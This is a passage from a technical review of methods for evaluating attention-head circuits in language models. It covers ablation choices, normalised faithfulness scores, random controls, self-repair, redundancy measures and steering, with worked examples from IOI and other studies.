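| Prompt the model runs on | Components replaced | Source of the new values | Result if the selected heads carry the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Selected heads | Corrupted prompt | Performance falls |
| Ordinary | Everything else | Corrupted prompt | Performance holds up |
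| Corrupted | Selected heads | Ordinary prompt | Performance returns |
| Corrupted | Everything else | Ordinary prompt | Performance stays poor |

Keeping only the selected heads on an ordinary prompt and replacing everything else is a stricter test than restoring those heads on a corrupted prompt, though both should give the right answer. After a restoration, information from the ordinary prompt can pass from the selected heads through any later component, whereas replacing everything else blocks those routes.

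In practice, experimenters who ablate "everything else" often ablate only the other heads and leave the MLPs intact. GPT-2 small cannot do IOI without its first MLP, so no list of heads could pass if the experimenter ablated the MLPs too. A list that passes with the MLPs intact is sufficient only in combination with them.

Replacing a head's whole output affects every later component that reads it, while replacing a single connection changes the input to only one of them. Miller and colleagues argue that the test should match the claim, so a circuit defined by its connections needs connection-level ablation, and one defined at particular token positions needs ablation at those positions. A head ranking usually specifies neither connections nor positions, so the matching test replaces each selected head's whole output at every position.

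### Necessity, sufficiency, faithfulness and completeness

These experiments support four different claims:

- **Necessity.** Removing the selected heads makes the model worse at the task.
- **Sufficiency.** The model can still do the task when only the selected heads are left.
- **Faithfulness.** With only the selected heads left, the output stays close to the full model's, without becoming much worse or much better.
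- **Completeness.** The selection includes everything that the model uses for the task.

The same experiment measures sufficiency and faithfulness, but a circuit can be sufficient without being faithful. The 26-head IOI circuit had 259% of the full model's logit difference on TripleIO prompts, so it could do the task but did not reproduce the full model's behavior.

Papers define completeness differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a circuit is complete if removing it lowers performance to the level of a fully ablated model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats necessity and completeness as the same thing and measures both by the accuracy that remains after removing the circuit. Wang and colleagues' test is harder to pass because it compares the isolated circuit with the full model for every subset of the circuit's heads, not only the whole circuit.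 The IOI circuit failed this test on the worst subsets they found.

A selection can also seem sufficient without being necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses zero ablation to evaluate sets of heads in a Llama model with about three billion parameters. For several languages, keeping only a comparison set called "near-zero" preserved more accuracy than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet removing the near-zero set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the remaining heads may have been redundant, or that zeroing the others removed interference. Testing the model only with the selected heads kept would not have revealed this difference.

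The reverse can happen too. Removing useful heads may have little effect because other heads compensate for them.

### Measuring the output and normalising the score

Accuracy is easier to interpret than the logit difference but may not show why a model failed. Pinier and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy on four-option questions from 71.5% to below 25%, and removing 800 lowered it to zero. A model that had lost the pattern but still picked one of the options at random would score about 25%, so removing 800 heads did more than remove the model's knowledge of the pattern.

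To compare results across tasks, researchers often normalise the output measure:

$$F = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

Here *b* is the full model's result on ordinary prompts, *b′* is its result on corrupted prompts, and *m* is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated. If the logit differences are 3.5, 0.1 and 3.1, then

$$F = \frac{3.1-0.1}{3.5-0.1} = 0.88$$

The circuit recovers 88% of the gap between the corrupted and ordinary results. The same formula can measure the effect of removing the selected heads. If the logit difference after removal were 1.2, the score would be 0.32, so removal would have eliminated 68% of the gap.

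The baseline affects the score. If the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, so that *b′* was −3.5, a circuit with the same logit difference of 3.1 would score 0.94. Some papers use a fully ablated model as the baseline instead. This gives the same result as the corrupted run when every replacement comes from the corrupted prompt. With zero or mean ablation, the two baselines can differ.

#### When the denominator is small

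The score is unstable if the model performs almost equally well on ordinary and corrupted prompts. An error of 0.05 in *m* changes the score by only 0.015 when the gap is 3.4, but by 0.42 when the gap is 0.12.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found such cases when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about marketing, and measured the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones:

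| Question | Full model, *b* | Corrupted run, *b′* | Circuit, *m* | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, a difference of 0.14 between the circuit and the model produced a score above 2 because the denominator was only 0.12. On question 2, the model did better on the corrupted prompt, which made the denominator negative. The circuit did worse than the model, but its score of 1.32 suggests that it did better. On question 3, the circuit failed badly. None of the circuits closely matched the model, but the three scores average 0.63, which looks like moderate success.

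Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative:

$$F_{\text{bounded}} = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{b-m}{b-b'}\right|,\,1\right)$$

The bounded score penalises a circuit equally for falling short of the model and for overshooting it. It also gives 0.88 for the IOI example, because 3.1 lies between 0.1 and 3.5. The bound prevents extreme values from dominating an average, but the formula still divides by the same gap. Questions 1 and 3 both score zero, although the circuit's error was 0.14 on one and 1.09 on the other. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) marks the ordinary score as invalid when the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. Reporting *m*, *b* and *b′* alongside the score lets readers see these cases.

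A circuit can also score above 1 because it leaves out components that affect the full model's result, rather than because the denominator is small. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports such a circuit, which scored 3.48 on one type of ambiguous sentence. Including more components brought the score closer to 1, slowly and unevenly.

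Averaging logit differences across prompts before dividing reduces the influence of prompts where the full model's difference is tiny. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on IOI, where the average of the per-prompt percentages was substantially higher and a few of those percentages exceeded 10,000%. Averaging first is more stable, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the spread across prompts is worth reporting too.

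### How far these choices move the result

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced heads with their mean outputs at every position where the circuit does not use them. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections, and when Miller and colleagues cut the connections outside it instead, the median recovery rose well above 100%.

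Removing whole heads tests a larger circuit than the published diagram shows, because every remaining head can still send its output to all the others. Cutting the unlisted connections raises the logit difference, so some of them evidently lower it. This result is stronger evidence against the diagram than against the list of heads, because the test that produced the 87% was suitable for evaluating the list.

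The figure of 87% is not a fixed property of the list either. Miller and colleagues found that recovery changed with several other details:

- Resampled values gave lower recovery than means. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every position gave lower recovery than ablating only at the positions specified by the circuit.
- Recovery was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.
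- Using more prompts to calculate the means steadily raised recovery. The original experiment used only about seven per template.

Miller and colleagues also re-examined the compiled models on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and the two older methods. In the model that calculates the proportion of "x" tokens, one connection carries only position information, which zero ablation destroys but resampling leaves intact. The reference circuit included this connection, but the discovery methods used resampling, which does not show that the connection matters. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted all three methods to work on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. The earlier low scores were therefore partly due to the methods and the labels relying on different types of ablation, even though the labels came from a known program.

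Later experiments have confirmed that the replacement matters. Seth and colleagues tested circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small in two ways, patching outside connections with corrupted values and setting outside components to zero:

| Discovery method | Score with corrupted values | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.698 |
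| The same, with an adaptive gradient path | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| A learned mask (IBCircuit) | 0.490 | 0.709 |

The learned mask does worse than the adaptive-path method when ablation substitutes corrupted values, but much better when it substitutes zeros. The comparison used one random seed and changed the unit of ablation as well as the replacement value, so the change in value may not explain the whole reversal.

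*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) varies only the replacement values. It ranks the IOI heads by the effect of ablating each one alone and measures how well the ranking finds backup heads. The AUC was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits evaluated with corrupted values sometimes stopped working under mean ablation. Accuracy on the docstring task fell to zero in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but was still 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

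Comparisons between sets of components can be more stable than absolute scores. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. However, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits under resample, mean and zero ablation, so changing the replacement doesn't fix every problem. An evaluator can at least repeat the main comparison with a second replacement and treat any result that changes sign as unresolved.

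### Whether estimated effects match measured ones

When a ranking comes from attribution patching, running the actual patches on the same prompts shows how accurate the estimates are, but not whether the model depends on the selected heads as a group.

Pinier and colleagues' correlation of 0.983 between the two methods across the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B was a Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, was 0.60. The top lists still overlapped heavily, by 95% for the top 20, 90% for the top 50 and 91% for the top 150.

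These results are compatible because a few large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation gives every head's rank equal weight. An invented example with ten heads shows how this works:

| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
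| Estimated effect | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The estimate ranks the three important heads in the right order but misorders most of the others, whose effects are all close to zero. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the Spearman correlation is 0.59.

The value of 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B is better than it may seem. If an estimate ranks *n* heads correctly except for *s* consecutive ranks that it shuffles at random, the expected Spearman correlation is about

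$$\rho \approx 1-\left(\frac{s}{n}\right)^3$$

An estimate that ranked only the top 150 of 5,120 heads correctly would have a correlation of about 0.09. To reach 0.60 this way, it would have to rank about 1,350 heads correctly. The two methods must therefore agree to some extent well beyond the top 150.

Attribution patching is a good substitute for activation patching when choosing the top 20 or 150 heads in this model. It is less suitable for computing average precision or AUC if many of the labelled heads have small effects, because those metrics also depend on the lower ranks. Pinier and colleagues caution that the two methods' complete rankings are not interchangeable, and that results from one model do not establish that attribution patching is equally accurate in the 16 others they studied.

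Pinier and colleagues used ablations, rather than relying on patching scores alone, to judge how much the model's performance depended on the selected heads, because even perfect agreement with patching would not predict the ablation result. The patching score measures how much a head's average clean output, inserted at the last position of a corrupted prompt, raises the probability of the right answer. In the ablation experiment, they instead zeroed whole groups of heads at every position of clean prompts.

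Two estimates of the same patching effect can also disagree. Li and Subramani scored components with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution between layers. The average Spearman correlation between the scores was 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of only 0.23. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Measuring some of the effects directly is worth the extra computation when estimates disagree this much.

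### Random controls and intervals

Removing any group of heads may damage a model, so a fall in performance does not by itself show that the selection was good. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a language model ignore its instructions. They ranked its heads by direct effect on the output, by relative contribution to the residual stream, and by a score that combines the two. For correctly detected attacks and correctly accepted benign prompts, they ablated the six leading heads under each rule and tested the classifier on 30,000 prompts:

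| Heads chosen for | Selection rule | Fall in F1 | Fall in attacks detected | Fall in benign prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detecting attacks | Direct effect | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detecting attacks | Contribution | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Accepting benign prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Accepting benign prompts | Direct effect | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
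| Accepting benign prompts | Contribution | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

F1 here measures how well the classifier detects attacks. It was about 0.91 before ablation and fell by between 0.007 and 0.015 under every rule. Bouger and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads have a causal role, and suggest that the effects are small because other heads compensate.

The results do not include a random control. If ablating six random heads also lowered F1 by about 0.01, these experiments would give no reason to prefer any of the three rules. Ablating the heads chosen by the combined score had the largest effect for attacks, but for benign prompts the largest effect came from ablating those chosen by direct effect alone. The heads chosen for accepting benign prompts also had little effect on that task. Removing them mainly reduced the number of attacks detected, and when the direct-effect rule chose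 them, the classifier accepted 47 more benign prompts.

A confidence interval shows how much the result might vary with another sample of prompts. About 10,000 of the test prompts were attacks. Suppose an ablation changed the classifier's decision on 1,000 of them, some in each direction. The standard error of the net change would be about √1,000, or 32, and the 95% interval would be about ±62. The intervals for losses of 117 and 257 attacks would both exclude zero, so sampling error probably does not explain either loss. But testing more prompts would not show whether ablating six other heads would have the same effect. Smaller experiments have much wider intervals. With 200 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points.

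Pinier and colleagues' results show that the effect of removing heads can be misleading without a control. In Llama-3.1-70B, they removed the 800 heads whose attention most closely matched a pattern of focusing on distinctive symbols, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads lowered the median accuracy to below 50%, so the selected heads were less important than random ones.

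Li and Subramani build the control into their definition of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random removed}}-\text{acc}_{\text{selected removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{full model}}}$$

If accuracy is 90% for the full model, 80% without the random components and 30% without the selected ones, necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56. Their controls have the same number of heads and MLPs as the selected circuit but share no components with it, and they report 95% intervals for the resulting scores. Neither their controls nor Pinier and colleagues' are matched by layer. Bouger and colleagues' highest-scoring heads were mostly in the last two of 12 layers, so a fair control would also draw mainly from those layers. It would need several random draws, because random sets vary in how much removing them reduces performance.

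Selected components can easily pass a random control when most components do little for the task. In *Circuit Condensation*, median accuracy was 0.52 after removing an IOI circuit's connections and 0.98 after removing the same number of random connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits beat all 100 of its random sets of the same size.

Ablating components selected for a different task is a harder control to pass than ablating random ones. Li and Subramani compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with the average effect of ablating the circuits for five other tasks. With integrated gradients, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of these circuits had passed the random control, so they contained important components, but those components were nearly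 as important for other tasks.

This result applies less directly to a list of attention heads because MLPs made up much of the circuits, including more than 90% of the integrated-gradient circuits in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks were heads. One of those heads attended 7.9 times as much to the beginning-of-text token as to the rest of the prompt. Removing such a head could lower the IOI logit difference even if the head has no part in choosing between the names.

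## Redundant, opposing and interacting heads

Ablating one head at a time measures what the model loses while every other head still works. This measures a head's importance accurately only if the heads contribute independently. When another head can perform the same function, the measured effect understates the head's importance. When several heads depend on one another, each can be credited with the whole group's effect.

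### Single, joint and Shapley effects

Suppose a task depends on two heads, A and B, and the logit difference is 3 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails. In one model either head is enough, and in another the task needs both:

| Heads left intact | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 3 | 0 |
| Only B | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

If either head suffices, removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other head is enough. Single ablations would suggest that neither head matters, yet removing both causes the full drop of 3. If the task needs both heads, removing either one causes a drop of 3, so the single effects add up to 6, twice the largest possible drop.

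Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors, avoid both errors in the total. Start with all *n* heads ablated, restore them one at a time, and record how much each adds. A head's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order:

$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{h\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{h\}) - v(S)\big]$$

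Here *N* is the set of all *n* heads, and *v*(*S*) is the logit difference when only the heads in *S* are intact. If either head suffices, A adds 3 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 1.5. If both heads are needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its value is again 1.5.

| Score | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
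| Fall from removing A alone | 0 | 3 |
| Fall from removing B alone | 0 | 3 |
| Fall from removing both | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of A | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | −3 | 3 |

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, but they are identical for these two models. The interaction in the last row tells the models apart:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

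It is negative for heads that can replace each other and positive for heads that need each other.

Shapley values also shrink as a group of interchangeable heads grows. If any one of ten heads could supply the 3 logits, each would get a value of 0.3. An independent head worth 0.5 would then rank above all ten, although the group contributes six times as much. Computing exact values for a whole model is also infeasible, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

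### Chains, backups and opposition in IOI

Some heads in the IOI circuit depend on each other, because the duplicate token and induction heads act through the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that gave the wrong position for the first "John". This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Adding the two effects would count nearly all of the position information twice.

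Some effects in the same circuit are nearly additive. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing the name information lowered it by 1.78. Reversing both lowered it by 6.71, close to the separate effects' sum of 6.32. Single-head scores alone don't show which effects can be added.

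Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they come closer to the case where either head suffices. After the removal, heads that had contributed only slightly became the main contributors, and the negative name movers wrote less strongly against the correct name.

Removing a head can weaken the heads that oppose it, and this can hide its loss even if no other head takes over its job. Suppose the name movers add 2.0 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1.5. If removing the name movers reduces the opposition to 0.5, the logit difference falls by 1.0 instead of 2.0. McDougall and colleagues (2023) described a mechanism for this that they called copy suppression, in which some heads lower the score of a token in the prompt when earlier components already predict it. Once the name movers are gone, these heads have less of a prediction to suppress.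 *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of the backup behaviour in IOI to copy suppression.

Removing a negative name mover from the intact model raises the logit difference, but the head is not necessarily a defect. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the loss from mistakes during training. For example, suppose the negative heads lower the logit difference from 5.0 to 3.5. Considering only the two names, the model's training loss rises by 0.02 when its preferred name is right and falls by 1.48 when it is wrong. The hedge would lower the average loss if the preferred name were wrong more than about 1.5% of the time.

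### Self-repair beyond IOI

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found compensation outside the IOI task. They studied a seven-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They compared each layer's direct effect on the most likely next token with the effect of ablating that layer.

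For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes away information that later layers use. In two examples, ablating an attention layer with a large direct effect made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less. The compensation was partial, as ablation still lowered the token's logit on average.

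Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause of self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. GPT-2 may well have learned some redundancy this way, but McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on one task. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect (DE) that does not show up in the output:

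$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This test was run on up to a million tokens per model, and the results were averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was almost always incomplete.

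The amount of compensation differed greatly between tokens, which the averages do not show. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but they had no clear relationship to its ablation effects. An evaluator therefore cannot correct single-head scores by assuming that the model repairs a fixed share of every effect.

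Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream. The new factor *S′* is then smaller, and everything the other components wrote counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

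Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even if no later head or MLP changes its output.

The same formula applies approximately to the logit difference, which is usually much smaller than a raw logit. With a logit difference of 3.5 instead of 15, the first term is only 0.07 and the measured fall is 0.44. Normalisation should therefore distort IOI scores less than it distorts raw logits.

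Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote but erase less after the ablation. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. They also discuss a broader explanation, iterative inference, which they describe as speculative. On this hypothesis, each layer refines the same running prediction and so corrects errors from earlier layers.

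### Ablating many heads at once

One remedy is to measure each head's effect while many others are missing. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find the heads that carry information from an image to the text when a model names the main object in a picture. Ablating heads one at a time had revealed little. In 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit.

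For each image, they ablated a random 75% of the heads, recorded the logit of the answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ablating a head here meant replacing the image information it reads with an average over other images. They then fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

The variable *x* is 1 if the head was intact and 0 if it was ablated, and the coefficient θ is the head's score. Across ten models, the linear fit explained on average more than 77% of the variance in held-out runs. The remaining variance must come from interactions between heads or imprecise coefficients, because the same ablation on the same image always gives the same logit.

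If the ablations are independent, θ estimates the average difference between runs with the head and runs without it. In the two-head models this average depends on the share of heads ablated, *p*. A head that could be replaced by its partner scores 3*p*, and a head that needs its partner scores 3(1 − *p*):

| Share of heads ablated | Score if either head suffices | Score if both heads are needed |
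|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.38 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 0.38 |

Ablating a large share of heads at once reveals redundant heads because their substitutes are usually ablated too. Kim and colleagues tried ablation ratios from 12.5% to 87.5%. They evaluated each resulting ranking by how many top heads it took to restore 80% of the logit, and how many had to be removed to reduce it below 20%. Rankings from ratios above 50% needed fewer heads on both tests and gave similar results to one another, as one would expect if interchangeable heads carry much of the image information.

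The same setting could work badly for a task with long chains of heads. If a head depends on two others, both are intact in only one run in 16 at 75% ablation, so the head would score 0.19 in a task worth 3 logits. The route from previous token heads to name movers in IOI has four steps, though the duplicate heads in each role would reduce the problem.

At the 75% setting, the ranking needed fewer heads than rankings by attention, single ablation or chance. Removing the behaviour took many more heads than restoring it, and the gap grew with model size, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even if it leaves out most of the heads that could produce it.

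The method needs about 0.81 GPU hours per image, or about 160 hours for the 200 images in the main experiment. Single ablation takes 1,024 runs per image in this model, about a tenth as many as the method. The method also gives each head only one coefficient, so it cannot show which heads replace each other.

#### Separating substitutes from partners

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives each head several numbers instead of one. For a small group of heads, it tests every combination of intact and ablated heads and records each head's gain, which is how much the head adds to the logit difference in that combination. A head's redundancy is its gain when it is the only intact head in the group, minus its lowest gain in any combination. Its synergy is its highest gain minus its gain alone.

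In the two-head models, a head that its partner can replace has a redundancy of 3 and a synergy of 0, while a head that needs its partner has a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 3. The method therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley value.

They applied it to ten IOI heads from five roles, which have 1,024 combinations. The rest of GPT-2 small stayed intact. These are the results for six of the heads:

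| Head | Role | Lowest gain | Gain alone | Highest gain | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

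Name mover head 10.0 hurts performance when it is the only intact head of the ten, but adds 0.78 in its best combination, which fits the name movers' dependence on the S-inhibition heads. The results for pairs of heads also fit the known circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were redundant (0.23) with no synergy, as expected of two routes to the same signal. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy.

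Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to activation patching, but this is true only when patching restores one head while the other nine are ablated. Wang and colleagues found these heads with a different test, patching a head in the intact model. Aghilar and colleagues also say that head 9.6 has a negative lowest gain because it is a backup head, although Wang and colleagues list it as a primary name mover. The negative gain may instead help explain why some causal methods rank 9.6 so low, since the head can lower the logit difference when certain other heads are present.

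The numbers depend on which heads are in the group. In a second analysis with 26 heads, the gain from 8.6 alone fell from 0.47 to 0.02. Pairs of name movers showed more synergy (0.27) than redundancy (0.17) in the group of ten, but slightly more redundancy (0.24) than synergy (0.20) in the larger group. Negative name mover 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.05 when it was the only intact head of the 26 and lowered it by at least 2.02 in its worst combination, so even the sign of its effect depended on which other heads were intact. This list of 26 differs from the published one by three heads.

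The ten-head experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU, but each extra head doubles the number of combinations. Twenty-six heads have 67 million combinations, so an experiment of that size has to sample them and may miss the extremes. The ten-head experiment also used only 30 prompts in each of five repetitions. Taking the lowest and highest of 512 gains per head tends to select gains that sampling error has made extreme, which can inflate both redundancy and synergy.

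### Redundant heads in a validation

A redundant head can belong to the reference set even if ablating it alone has no effect. Suppose a ranking's top 20 includes head 10.1, a backup name mover. It is a true positive against the 26-head reference set, but an effect-based check counts it as a false positive if ablating it in the intact model changes nothing. The checks can disagree because the label describes what the head does after the name movers have been removed.

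An evaluator can resolve the ambiguity by ablating head 10.1 in the intact model, then ablating it again with the three name movers removed. If the ablation has an effect only in the second test, the head is a backup. If it has no effect in either test, that suggests the head's place in the ranking is a mistake.

Wang and colleagues used a similar check to justify each head in their circuit. For each head, they searched for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its effect. They found such a set for every head, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The backup heads had the smallest effects. The check would be more convincing with a control, because an equally thorough search might also find a set that makes an unrelated head look useful.

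Opposing heads cause a different problem, because their effects can partly cancel when an evaluator ablates the whole selection at once. If removing the helpful heads lowers the score by 2.0 and removing the negative ones raises it by 1.5, the net fall could be as small as 0.5, no more than random heads might produce. Ablating the two groups separately as well as together keeps the evaluator from underrating a good selection.

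### Whether backup heads belong to the mechanism

Wang and colleagues argue for including backup heads by analogy with a model that runs two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. An explanation that included only one circuit would leave out something the model uses. It would also wrongly imply that removing that circuit destroys the behaviour.

The analogy is imperfect. Both circuits in the example are active in every run, but backup heads do little until an experimenter removes the name movers, which is the main argument for the 18-head list. Including backup heads also helped little in Wang and colleagues' search for worst cases, where the mismatches with the full model were about as large for the 26-head circuit as for the 13-head one.

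Copy suppression and normalisation weaken the case for treating backup as a separate role. If a head suppresses "Mary" less because nothing else is predicting "Mary", it is following its usual rule on an unusual input. The description of the mechanism should include that rule, and the compensation follows from it.

The strongest evidence for including a backup head would come from runs without ablation. If, on some natural prompts, the name movers write little and the backup head writes more, then its role is part of how the unmodified model works. Ablation studies cannot provide this evidence, even on ordinary text, because the ablation itself causes the damage that backup heads respond to.

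## Measuring the effect of steering the selected heads

A steering test pushes the selected heads toward a chosen output, such as "John" instead of "Mary", and measures how often the model gives that output. Steering is less likely to succeed by accident than ablation is to lower a score by accident, because few of the many kinds of damage that make a model worse also make it give one particular answer.

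### Two ways to steer through heads

One way is to change where the heads read. Suppose a prompt contains a target passage and several competing ones. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Mark the token positions of the target and of the competing passages.
2. In each selected head, add a constant *B* to the raw attention score of every target token and subtract *B* from that of every competing token.
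3. Let the softmax turn the altered scores into attention weights, and run the rest of the model as usual.
4. Repeat the edit for every token the model generates.

If *b* is the amount added at position *j* (*B*, −*B* or zero), the new attention weight is

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{h,j} = \frac{\alpha_{h,j}\,e^{b_j}}{\sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\,e^{b_i}}$$

Adding a bias before the softmax is the same as multiplying the attention weights and rescaling them to sum to one. A bias of 5 multiplies a weight by about 148 before the rescaling.

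The other way is to add a vector to what the heads write. *REAL* (2025) divides this procedure into three steps: select the heads, compute a vector for each one from its activations, and add the scaled vector while the model generates text. The best-known version is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make a model more truthful. They ran the model on truthful and untruthful answers, and took the difference between a head's average outputs on the two as its steering direction *u*. If *z* is the head's output before its output matrix *W*, and σ is the standard deviation of that output along *u*, the head then writes

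$$o'_h = W_O^h\,(z_h + \beta\,\sigma_h u_h)$$

where β sets the strength.

An attention bias contains no information about the answer. A name mover steered this way can copy "John" instead of "Mary", but only if "John" is in the prompt. An added vector, however, can make a head write something that it would not write on any prompt.

### Control and ordinary use

Successful steering shows that the selected heads can control the output, but not that the unmodified model uses them to do so. The model may normally rely on other components.

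Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to edit facts stored in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. Then they edited the weights of a single MLP layer to replace the fact with a false one.

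Tracing effects hardly predicted where edits would work. At layer 6, the usual layer to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

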